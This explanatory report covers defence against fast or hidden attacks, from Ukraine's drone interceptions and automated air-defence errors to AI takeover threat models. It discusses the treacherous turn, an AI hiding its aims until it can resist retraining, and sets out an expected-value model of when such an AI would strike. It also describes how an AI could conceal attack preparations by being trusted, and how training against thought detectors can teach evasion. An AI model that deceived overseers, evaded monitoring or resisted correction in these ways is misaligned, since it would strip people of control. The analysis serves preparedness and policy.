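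The gap between fast and slow drones is probably more reliable than the totals, because the same people counted both in the same way. In October, the interception rates were 66% for jet-powered drones and 89% for the others, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). In one week of late November, jet-powered drones made up about 60% of launches but nearly 80% of the drones that got through, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Speed leaves defenders less time for every step and rules out some of the cheaper weapons. Fighter aircraft do much of the intercepting of jet-powered drones.

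The number of drones launched matters as well as the share stopped. CSIS (2025) found that Russia often lost more than 75% of its Shaheds but increased its launches from about 200 a week in September 2024 to over 1,000 by March 2025. At a 75% loss rate, 50 drones get through out of 200, and 250 out of 1,000. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped about 83% of some 1,900 drones, and more than 300 still got through, though some of those were decoys. To let only 50 through, Ukraine would have had to stop about 97%.

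This is why Pettyjohn and Campbell give so much weight to nets, shelters and spreading forces out. A net over a road works without anyone having to detect a drone or decide how to respond, and as long as it is intact, it works as well against the fiftieth drone as against the first.

### Letting the machine fire

Navies left some of these decisions to machines long before drones became common. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, can search for incoming missiles, determine from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, fire, and check the result without a person approving each target. A crew member switches it to automatic and can stop it. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx on a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, roughly six seconds from impact.

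US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It is less strict about supervised systems that protect a base or a ship from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they target objects rather than people. Such a system has fewer chances to make mistakes because it defends a small space for a short time against things that look very unlike anything friendly. Mistakes still happen, however. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down the American aircraft towing its target, though both crew members survived.

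Patriot, a US missile system with a much longer range, had worse accidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile diving at the battery's radar, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

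A person did approve the shot at the Tornado, but this added little because the crew had little to go on except the machine's classification. They had about a minute to decide and believed they were the target. In the second shootdown, which Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), officers were still deciding what to do about an apparent ballistic missile when one of them ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired. The officers did not realise that the order amounted to approval to fire.

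A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. Three serious mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of less than 0.01%, which would be excellent in most machines. But because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile attack, it still meant one mistake for every three real attacks. Missile defences against rare attacks have the same base-rate problem as intrusion alarms, and their false alarms can kill people.

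For drones, the remedy may be to make the firing rule stricter where a mistake would do more harm. Shooting down one of your own $1,500 drones is a small loss, so a gun could fire automatically at small, slow objects in airspace that piloted aircraft have been told to avoid. Anything the size or speed of a piloted aircraft would need a second, independent identification. This would protect friendly pilots but slow the response to jet-powered drones, which already get through most often.

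### Faster or smaller attackers

Saturation applies to any attackers that the defence has to stop one at a time. Smaller attackers make it worse because an enemy can send more of them and sensors detect them later. The distance at which a radar can detect an object is proportional to the fourth root of the area that reflects its signal. A machine reflecting a ten-thousandth as much as one of the drones in the example would therefore be detected at 200 metres instead of 2 km. The gun would then have seven seconds, enough to stop one machine. Only weapons that cover an area, or defenders as numerous as the attackers, would help against machines too small for radar to detect.

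The cost of stopping each attacker also matters in other physical attacks. A defence that spends more on stopping each attacker than the enemy spends on making it can win a short fight but will struggle in a long one. The defender's disadvantage is far greater if the attackers copy themselves, because each extra one then costs the enemy nothing.

Drones cannot copy themselves, so defenders can also cut off the supply. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* recommends more long-range strikes on the places where Russia makes, stores and launches Shaheds, and action against the flow of Chinese electronics into Russian weapons. If Ukraine stops 83% of a wave, the remaining 17% can each explode only once, whereas replicators that survived would start multiplying again.

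Ukraine has also had years of practice against an enemy that attacks almost every night. *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, an October 2026 report by UA.News, puts the country's average interception rate against one jet-powered model at nearly 60% over three months. By late November the weekly rate for jet-powered Shaheds was 77%. The two figures cover slightly different drones, and the weather affects both, but the defenders do seem to be learning. They could learn this way because each failure, however terrible for the people it hit, left the country able to fight the next night, whereas a defence against replicators might have to work the first time anyone used it.

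## Would a capable adversary give any warning before it struck?

Ukraine's defenders know that more drones are coming and can usually watch them approach. Every response to an attack needs a similar period when the attack is visible but incomplete. Some researchers argue that a highly capable AI system would never give its opponents such a period. In their view, it would behave well for as long as people could stop it, then strike in a way people had not foreseen.

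### The treacherous turn

Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It describes an AI system whose goals differ from its makers' and which cooperates while it is weak, then attacks once it is strong enough to succeed. The system needs no malice, because cooperating is the best way for a weak system to keep people from switching it off. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a harmless AI and a patient hostile one would both pass. Bostrom added that each smarter generation of AI might cause fewer accidents, which would lead people to conclude that smarter systems are safer. That pattern would hold until a hostile system became strong enough to attack.

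Bostrom divided a takeover into secret preparation and open attack. In one of his examples, hidden nanofactories all over the world start producing poison gas or tiny robots at the same moment. Freitas's two-phase attack has the same structure.

In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky considered how quickly an AI might prepare an attack. In his example, an AI orders custom biological molecules from a commercial laboratory and pays someone to combine them, or tricks someone into doing it. The molecules form a crude machine that can build better ones. He imagined that these first steps might take about a week. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would do a year's worth of human thinking every 31 seconds, so it would have good reason to replace its slow human helpers with machines of its own.

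His 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, *AGI Ruin*, keeps this route and describes a possible ending in which the machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies and, on a timer, kill everyone within the same second. Defenders would have no time to respond. He also argues that tests on weaker systems cannot settle how a stronger one would behave, because an AI cannot weigh a real chance of defeating its makers until it has one. By then it can choose what they see, including how clever it appears.

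The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a slower story. A fictional AI secretly releases an engineered virus that leaves many people with cancer, and they give it more and more resources because they need its treatments. It turns to molecular machines only later. The people in the story all notice the pandemic but don't recognise it as an attack, so the response fails at confirming, the second of the five steps.

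*Will there be warning shots?*, the two men's online supplement to the book, says that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." A disaster clear enough to frighten people would come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might ask to go faster to build better defences against pandemics. The size of such a disaster would also be misleading, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage a superintelligence could.

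The intrusions of 2026 fit this account in one respect, since the agents were weak enough to be caught and often wrote openly about what they planned to do. But the intrusions fit equally well with the possibility that AI systems are bad at hiding and will still be bad at it when they become more dangerous. We would expect good behaviour beforehand whether or not an AI was planning a treacherous turn, so the argument is hard to test and its force comes mostly from its logic.

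### What an attack needs in the physical world

Vermeer, who wrote RAND's study of last-resort measures, also led a 2025 RAND study of whether an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team took the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat and tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They concluded that an AI would have to have the goal of causing extinction and control the necessary physical systems. It would also need to be able to win human help, hide its actions for long enough, and keep going without people. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

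How much an attacker would have to hide depends on the method. Heating the Earth until nobody could live on it would take a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases, or tens of millions of tonnes a year for ten years. In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that somebody had been releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. The attack would release perhaps 2,000 times as much each year. The CFC-11 emissions had risen several years before the report, but a ten-year attack would still leave defenders years to respond, provided they could still find the factories and close them.

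A biological attack needs no such industry. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team could not determine whether such an attack was a likely extinction risk and would not rule it out. But killing everyone this way would be hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in communities that had isolated themselves. The AI would have to go after these survivors while the power stations and data centres it depended on were losing their staff.

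An AI that meant to outlive humanity would need robots able to run an economy before it attacked. It could not hide preparations on that scale, but it might not need to, because people would have their own reasons to build the robots. Robot factories would therefore be a warning only to people who already distrusted whatever would control the robots.

Nanotechnology would avoid much of this if an AI could develop it quickly and in secret. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that the approach was impossible, because mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that living cells already build complex molecules. Their dispute was about whether the machines could exist, but warning time depends more on how many experiments it would take to build them. In a report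 on deliberate misuse of AI by people, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists cyberattacks and bioweapons as near-term risks, followed by autonomous drones, and classes nanoweapons as a long-term risk.

Fast thinking shortens only part of the work of developing a weapon. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed but notes that the physical world may hold it back. If a weapon took 50 rounds of design and testing, each with ten days of thought and three days in the laboratory, people would need 650 days. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would need 155 days, and one that thought a million times as fast would still need 150, so either would have to hide about five months of laboratory work.

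Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently intelligent system needs far less evidence than people do. He points out that critics doubted even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely did so. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories over decades, and no such archive exists for nanomachines. *AGI Ruin* itself says that training an AI on a million failed attempts to build them would be too expensive, so the AI would have to generalise far beyond its training. An AI might be able to do that, but the protein example does not show it.

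The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, makes a different objection to the RAND study. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, says that an advanced AI could use methods other than the three RAND examined, and that it could take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people.

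The general point is right, and it means the attacker's task is considerably easier. But the Dutch example omits the four days of fighting against the German army before the bombing of Rotterdam. Conquest by threat also gives warning, because the victim must hear the demand before surrendering to it. An AI could gain control without any announcement through deception or bribery. The Observatory mentions both, and they fit its argument better than Rotterdam does.

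### Would the defenders have the same tools?

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become far more capable than people within a few years. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels, infects nearly everyone with slow, quiet diseases, and then triggers them all at once, killing most people within hours.

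In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences do not improve, even though the scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the Earth with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

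The effects of his biological defences multiply. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people within hours so they could isolate might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it 18-fold, and he gives a range of about 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. That is true at the top of his range but not at the bottom. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would leave 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. An attacker could also design something more contagious than measles.

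His case is stronger on early detection. Equipment that reads all the genetic material in the air could find a new virus that nobody had listed as dangerous. The attack in *AI 2027* depends on infecting people quietly before the trigger, so an alarm during that phase would give defenders the time to respond that the attacker was trying to deny them.

Buterin argues that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose, though he does not claim that people would win cleanly. He says this holds only if local authorities that the leading AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot hack all their defences at once, and it has not persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves.

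Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. But he says that by the time the defences were needed, the only AI systems able to build them might all be misaligned. Those systems could leave out the defences that mattered while making a show of funding the others. In the same discussion, Abram Demski says an AI's method would probably be better than any that people can anticipate and prepare for. Yudkowsky objects that defences are seldom ready before the threat appears. He asks where the AI is that talks people out of psychosis brought on by other AI systems, and why nobody built it beforehand.

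Tom Davidson replies that an AI holding back useful inventions would be taking a risk. Its developer could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious, and the developer could retrain the AI, perhaps removing its hostile goals. Kokotajlo thinks people would argue over whether the omission meant anything, as they argue today over whether a company's omissions are sinister. He allows that it would be different if everyone at the developer distrusted the AI and wanted the defences.

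The outcome also depends on how far apart the competitors are. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be decisive. Davidson thinks it matters less, because building physical infrastructure takes years for everyone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explains that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower, while faster growth widens it. A rival six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but less than 2% if it doubles every month. He considers a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, the worst case. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

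Rival AI systems could in theory also guard against one another by reporting plots that threatened their own positions. *AGI Ruin* argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would instead make a deal that left humanity out. They could check one another's promises by reasoning about one another's programs, which people cannot do. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's reply suggests that an AI might do better by betraying the others to humanity in exchange for 80% of everything. Another answers that people could not hold the AI to the bargain afterwards. If both are right, the AI's offer could still warn people of the plot, even though they would be foolish to rely on the deal.

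### When would it pay to strike early?

Davidson's point about retraining can be made precise. Let $p_0$ be a hostile AI's chance of success if it strikes now, $p_1$ its chance if it waits, and $s$ the chance that it survives unmodified until then. It strikes early if

$p_0 > s \times p_1$

An adversary might have a 0.2 chance of success if it strikes now and a 0.9 chance if it strikes later. If it has only a 0.2 chance of lasting that long, waiting lowers its overall chance of success to 0.18, so it strikes early and reveals itself. If its chance of lasting is 0.8, waiting raises its overall chance to 0.72, so it stays quiet.

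With these chances of success, the AI strikes early only if people are more than about 78% likely to catch it before it is ready. How hard it is to reach that level of detection depends on how long the AI has to wait.

| Time until the chance of success reaches 0.9 | Monthly chance of being caught that makes it strike early |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% |
| 6 months | 22% |
| 1 year | 12% |
| 2 years | 6% |

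Fairly modest monitoring could therefore force an AI that improves slowly to strike early, but not one that improves in a burst. Even an early strike succeeds one time in five in this example.

The model leaves out the option of never attacking, which Buterin's deterrence depends on. Suppose the AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and an undisturbed peace at 0.3, and good defences hold its later chance of success down to 0.2. If it has a 0.8 chance of staying unmodified, peace is worth 0.24, which is better than a 0.2 chance of winning now. If it has only a 0.2 chance of staying unmodified, peace is worth 0.06 and it attacks. The AI therefore has less to lose by attacking as people get closer to catching and retraining it.

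Building defences can also give an AI a reason to attack sooner, if it expects to be much weaker against them once they are finished. The safest time to build them is therefore before any AI could gain by attacking first.

The model also assumes that the AI knows its chances of success. A real AI would have to estimate them, and an overconfident one would attack too soon and give itself away. Testers could encourage caution by staging false opportunities to attack, so that the AI could never be sure an opportunity was real, but a cautious AI would also give less warning. Catching the AI may not end the threat either. *AGI Ruin* warns that training an AI against a detector of hostile thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly teaches it to have them in forms the detector misses. Bostrom noted that an AI might even accept being shut down if it expected its successor to have similar goals.

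There might also be no distinct moment of attack. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one expert distinguishes a quick takeover by a rogue AI from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their affairs bit by bit. A detector built to spot a sudden strike would miss gradual disempowerment.

### Signs of preparation

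RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Researchers watch for deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate, but an AI might hide these traits from its testers. Preparing an attack would also leave traces outside the AI, because the attacker would need resources.

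| Possible sign | What an attacker might need it for | How it could look innocent | What might still expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual computing | Running copies, designing weapons | It is spread thinly, or runs inside approved work | Computing that the stated work does not explain |
| Unusual payments | Renting machines, paying helpers | The money passes through ordinary businesses | Accounts with no real person behind them |
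| Unusual materials | Building equipment or weapons | The buyer has a legitimate use for them | Quantities larger than that use requires |
| Unusual laboratory orders | Making and testing biological agents | Real scientists believe in a harmless project | Screening, and comparing orders between suppliers |

An adversary would hide all four better by being trusted than by using any trick. If a company puts an AI in charge of its drug research, everyone expects large orders of chemicals and long computing jobs. Unusual activity is also harder to recognize in an economy that AI is changing quickly, because last year's records no longer show what is normal. Sampling the air for new viruses avoids this problem because it tests for the weapon rather than the preparations, but it gives a warning only after the release.

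Combining weak signs helps, but can still leave the chance of an attack low. Suppose one project in a million is a hidden attack, and each of the four signs is ten times as common in attacks as in honest work. If the signs are independent, seeing all four raises the odds of an attack 10,000-fold, but only to about 1%. That could justify a discreet inspection, but hardly a shutdown. Someone would also have to see all four signs, and the cloud provider, the bank, the chemical supplier and the laboratory would each normally see only one.

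## Who would decide on a response, and what could be prepared beforehand?

If an attack came with little warning, governments would have to make their main decisions after it had begun, probably without knowing who was behind it. In spring 2025, RAND began rehearsing that situation with officials, former officials and researchers. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times in two months and published the results that October.

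### A cyberattack with no known author

In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players discussed whether to take military action against the suspected countries and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

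The second half was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and nobody knew what their goals were.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. These responses are hard to combine, because a government would struggle to prepare for war with China while asking for its help.

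Once they knew they faced a rogue AI, players in every run wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Players also wanted to shut down only the most vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which ones those were. They had no list of infrastructure to protect first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

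There are reasons to discount their pessimism somewhat. The designers wrote the worldwide spread into the scenario and prepared the second half in advance, so the exercise could not show whether any response would have worked. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, including just one of the 12 in the third run. But all the players in the fourth run were officials, and players in every run called for faster attribution.

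### Why attribution takes time

To attribute an attack by AI agents, investigators have to find the machines it comes from, the model running on them, and the person, if any, who gave the orders. Finding the machines seldom identifies the attacker, because attackers work through other people's computers, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Identifying the model may not help either, since anyone can download a capable one. Intent is even harder to establish, because an agent breaking into a power company could look the same on the network whether it was following its owner's orders, obeying instructions that an outsider slipped into its input, or doing something nobody asked for.

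Attackers also plant false evidence. In February 2018 malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of the code pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that one of the main clues was forged. More than two and a half years later, in October 2020, the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Intelligence agencies had concluded much sooner that Russian military intelligence was responsible, but a government that wants its allies to act may need evidence it can show them.

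The US government has since made intent part of its definition of an AI incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices from the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. They count the actions as instructed if an adversary tricked the agent or built a hidden trigger into it. This distinction is reasonable for statistics and for assigning blame, but responders may be unable to tell in the first hours which kind of incident they have.

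Players in the RAND exercise wanted a team that could capture a copy of a hostile model and study it quickly. Most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and the government would also need records from the owners of the affected networks. A company whose model was under suspicion would have the best evidence and a reason to withhold it.

### Acting on weak evidence or acting late

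Suppose an attack has done one unit of damage when officials first meet, and the damage doubles every day until they respond. At that meeting they have a 50% chance of blaming the wrong party, and each day of investigation halves that chance. The table gives the expected harm for two responses. If the officials blame the wrong party, the first response, such as mobilising against a country, adds 128 units of harm, and the second adds eight.

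| Days of investigation | Damage by then | Chance of blaming the wrong party | Expected harm, costly mistake | Expected harm, cheap mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 65 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 34 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.3% | 16 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6% | 34 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.4% | 128.5 | 128 |

The officials do best to wait three days before the first response and one day before the second. By the seventh day, when the players in RAND's story learned the truth, the officials have little left to gain from being right. These numbers are invented, but with other numbers it would still make sense to act sooner when a mistaken response does less harm. Waiting helps only if the evidence improves, and an attacker who plants false clues may prevent that.

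Some measures make sense whoever is responsible. Players in the RAND exercise called these no-regret options. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Not knowing whether another attack was coming made the players favour more aggressive action and accept more disruption to prevent one. In a real crisis, the same uncertainty could push officials towards an aggressive, disruptive response while they still know little about who is responsible.

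### Launch on warning

Nuclear planners have faced the same choice for decades. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, where it could destroy American missiles in their silos. Launch on warning means firing those missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands.

On 9 November 1979, screens in US command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles and found no sign of an attack. After about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system.

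The officers could check the alarm because missiles take half an hour to arrive and because the sensors did not depend on the computer that raised it. Defenders of a network may have less time, and an intruder may have tampered with the records they would use to check an alarm.

People responding to an AI attack are in other ways better off than leaders responding to a missile attack. Cutting off a data centre might stop the attack, and its staff can reconnect it if the alarm was false, whereas missiles launched in retaliation can't be recalled and don't stop those already in flight. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against automatic retaliation than against automatic containment.

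The United States also keeps missiles on submarines, which an enemy would struggle to find. A president who knows these missiles would survive an attack has less need to launch on a warning that might be false. Similarly, a country whose hospitals and power stations can get through a week of network trouble can use that week to find out who attacked it.

### Giving machines authority in advance

The main argument for letting machines respond without waiting for human approval is speed. In *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, MeriTalk reports that workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If an AI system doubled its copies every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulator, there would be about 110 times as many after a six-hour wait for a decision. If automatic barriers stretched the doubling time to four hours, there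 would be fewer than three times as many after the same wait. The barriers would give people more time to decide how to deal with the attack themselves.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend something similar for AI developers. They advise writing a policy that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, and building systems that enforce the policy automatically. People still decide how to respond, but they do so beforehand, when they have time to debate it.

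The case for human approval is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo. An automatic system can repeat one mistake on millions of machines, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. Automation also makes responsibility harder to assign. If software cuts off a hospital's network and a patient dies, the blame might fall on the person who wrote the rule, the person who approved it, or the company that supplied the sensor.

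In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The word "major" could also mean many things. In the VOA article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 approved the shot with little information beyond the machine's recommendation.

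Human approval is most useful when the person has time and a separate source of information. When people have neither, it would be more honest to write and test a narrow rule for the machine. The rule might let software isolate its owner's machines and suspend its owner's AI agents. A person would still have to approve breaking into other people's computers or cutting off a whole region.

Leaders can also delegate to other people. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. This removed one reason for an enemy to strike Washington first, but it gave more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. The public learned the details only about forty years later.

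### What preparation can buy

The table sorts the main preparations by what they buy: earlier detection, faster decisions or slower damage.

| Measure | What it buys | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to report AI incidents | Earlier detection | Law in California and the EU; the US federal practices are voluntary |
| Agreed warning signs | Earlier detection | Proposed |
| National plan for cyber emergencies | Faster decisions | The US has one from 2016 and a draft update from 2024 |
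| Drills | Faster decisions | Researchers have held some with officials |
| Radio links that don't need the internet | Faster decisions | Exist, but carry little traffic |
| US–China incident channel | Faster decisions | Announced; no public account of it operating |
| Manual controls, backups and reserves | Slower damage | Exist in places, mostly for storms and equipment failures |

### Earlier detection

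California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities. In the EU, developers who sign the code of practice for the most capable models promise a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

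Such deadlines are more useful for learning from incidents than for stopping them. An attack that doubled every day would be four times as large after two days and about 33,000 times as large after 15. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify under that rule.

NIST, NSA and CISA take a broader view, advising developers to score the severity of near-misses as well as control incidents. They define a near-miss as an event that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May 2026 would probably have counted as at least a near-miss. The agencies also list notifying the government among their ten practices, but companies are free to ignore it.

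Someone in government also has to receive the reports and know what to do with them. In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its first report is due within 120 days, by early February 2027.

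Such reports come after something has gone wrong. To catch trouble earlier, governments and developers would need to agree on what to look for. In a 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies, RAND's European researchers recommended shared criteria for detection, better tracking of computing resources, and protection for employees who report dangers. They also noted that detection depends mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking. Nothing comparable exists for nanotechnology. Freitas's satellites and sampling networks are still proposals, and the threat they are meant to detect is still hypothetical.

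### Faster decisions

The United States has a plan for large cyberattacks, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. In December 2024 CISA published a draft update, which includes a scale running from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives (Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). Officials rank an incident by how serious they expect its consequences to be, so a program that was copying itself but had done little harm would be hard to rank. They might rate it yellow, for an incident that "could" have wider consequences, until shortly before it met the definition of black.

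RAND's European researchers found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A year later, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a similar problem in exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Because they had no agreed triggers, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

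FlowGPT had government backing, so acting against its developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The players also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. In the second half, a rival model with similar abilities appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer. A threshold written before the crisis would not remove these conflicts of interest, but it would make it harder to use them as an excuse for not acting.

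*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing gives officials a reason to prepare but does not specify when to cut off a network. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) argues that the US government should borrow from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, because experts in those fields prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing.

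A plan also has to specify who decides. A rogue AI on American soil could involve the owners of the data centre, the developer of the model, the electricity company, CISA, the FBI, the armed forces and the president. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) calls for clear federal accountability. The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders and a brief to coordinate, but the announcement does not give any of them the power to order a shutdown.

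AI companies have to settle the same question internally. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the federal practices advise companies to assess the risks before a training run or test, and to start or resume only when their leaders are satisfied. That advice addresses the failure at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm.

Drills test whether the people named in a plan can do what it requires. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend them for developers. A useful drill would include a missing decision-maker, a false alarm, and evidence that changes halfway through. RAND's exercise took only two hours and required no preparation, so time and effort are not good reasons to skip drills.

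The orders must also reach their recipients. In one of the RAND runs, players pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised much of the world's telephone and internet equipment. CISA coordinates SHARES, a network of shortwave radio stations that can pass messages when ordinary networks fail. It could carry a shutdown order but not the data that investigators need to exchange. Listeners would need to know that the order was real, since an AI system can imitate a voice. Code words that officials exchange in person beforehand would help and cost almost nothing.

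The public would need instructions too. Players in two of the RAND runs disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some compared this to civil defence, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery. In the European exercises, specific advice to the people most exposed seemed more useful than broad warnings or silence. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the AI industry is making its own worst-case plans.

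### A line to Beijing

In all four RAND runs, the players wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

The channel could speed up attribution considerably. An American official who saw agents attacking from Chinese data centres could ask China whether it knew about them, and a prompt warning from China might arrive before the attack was noticeable in the United States. Either government could lie, but one that wanted help against a rogue AI would have a reason to hand over evidence that the other could check.

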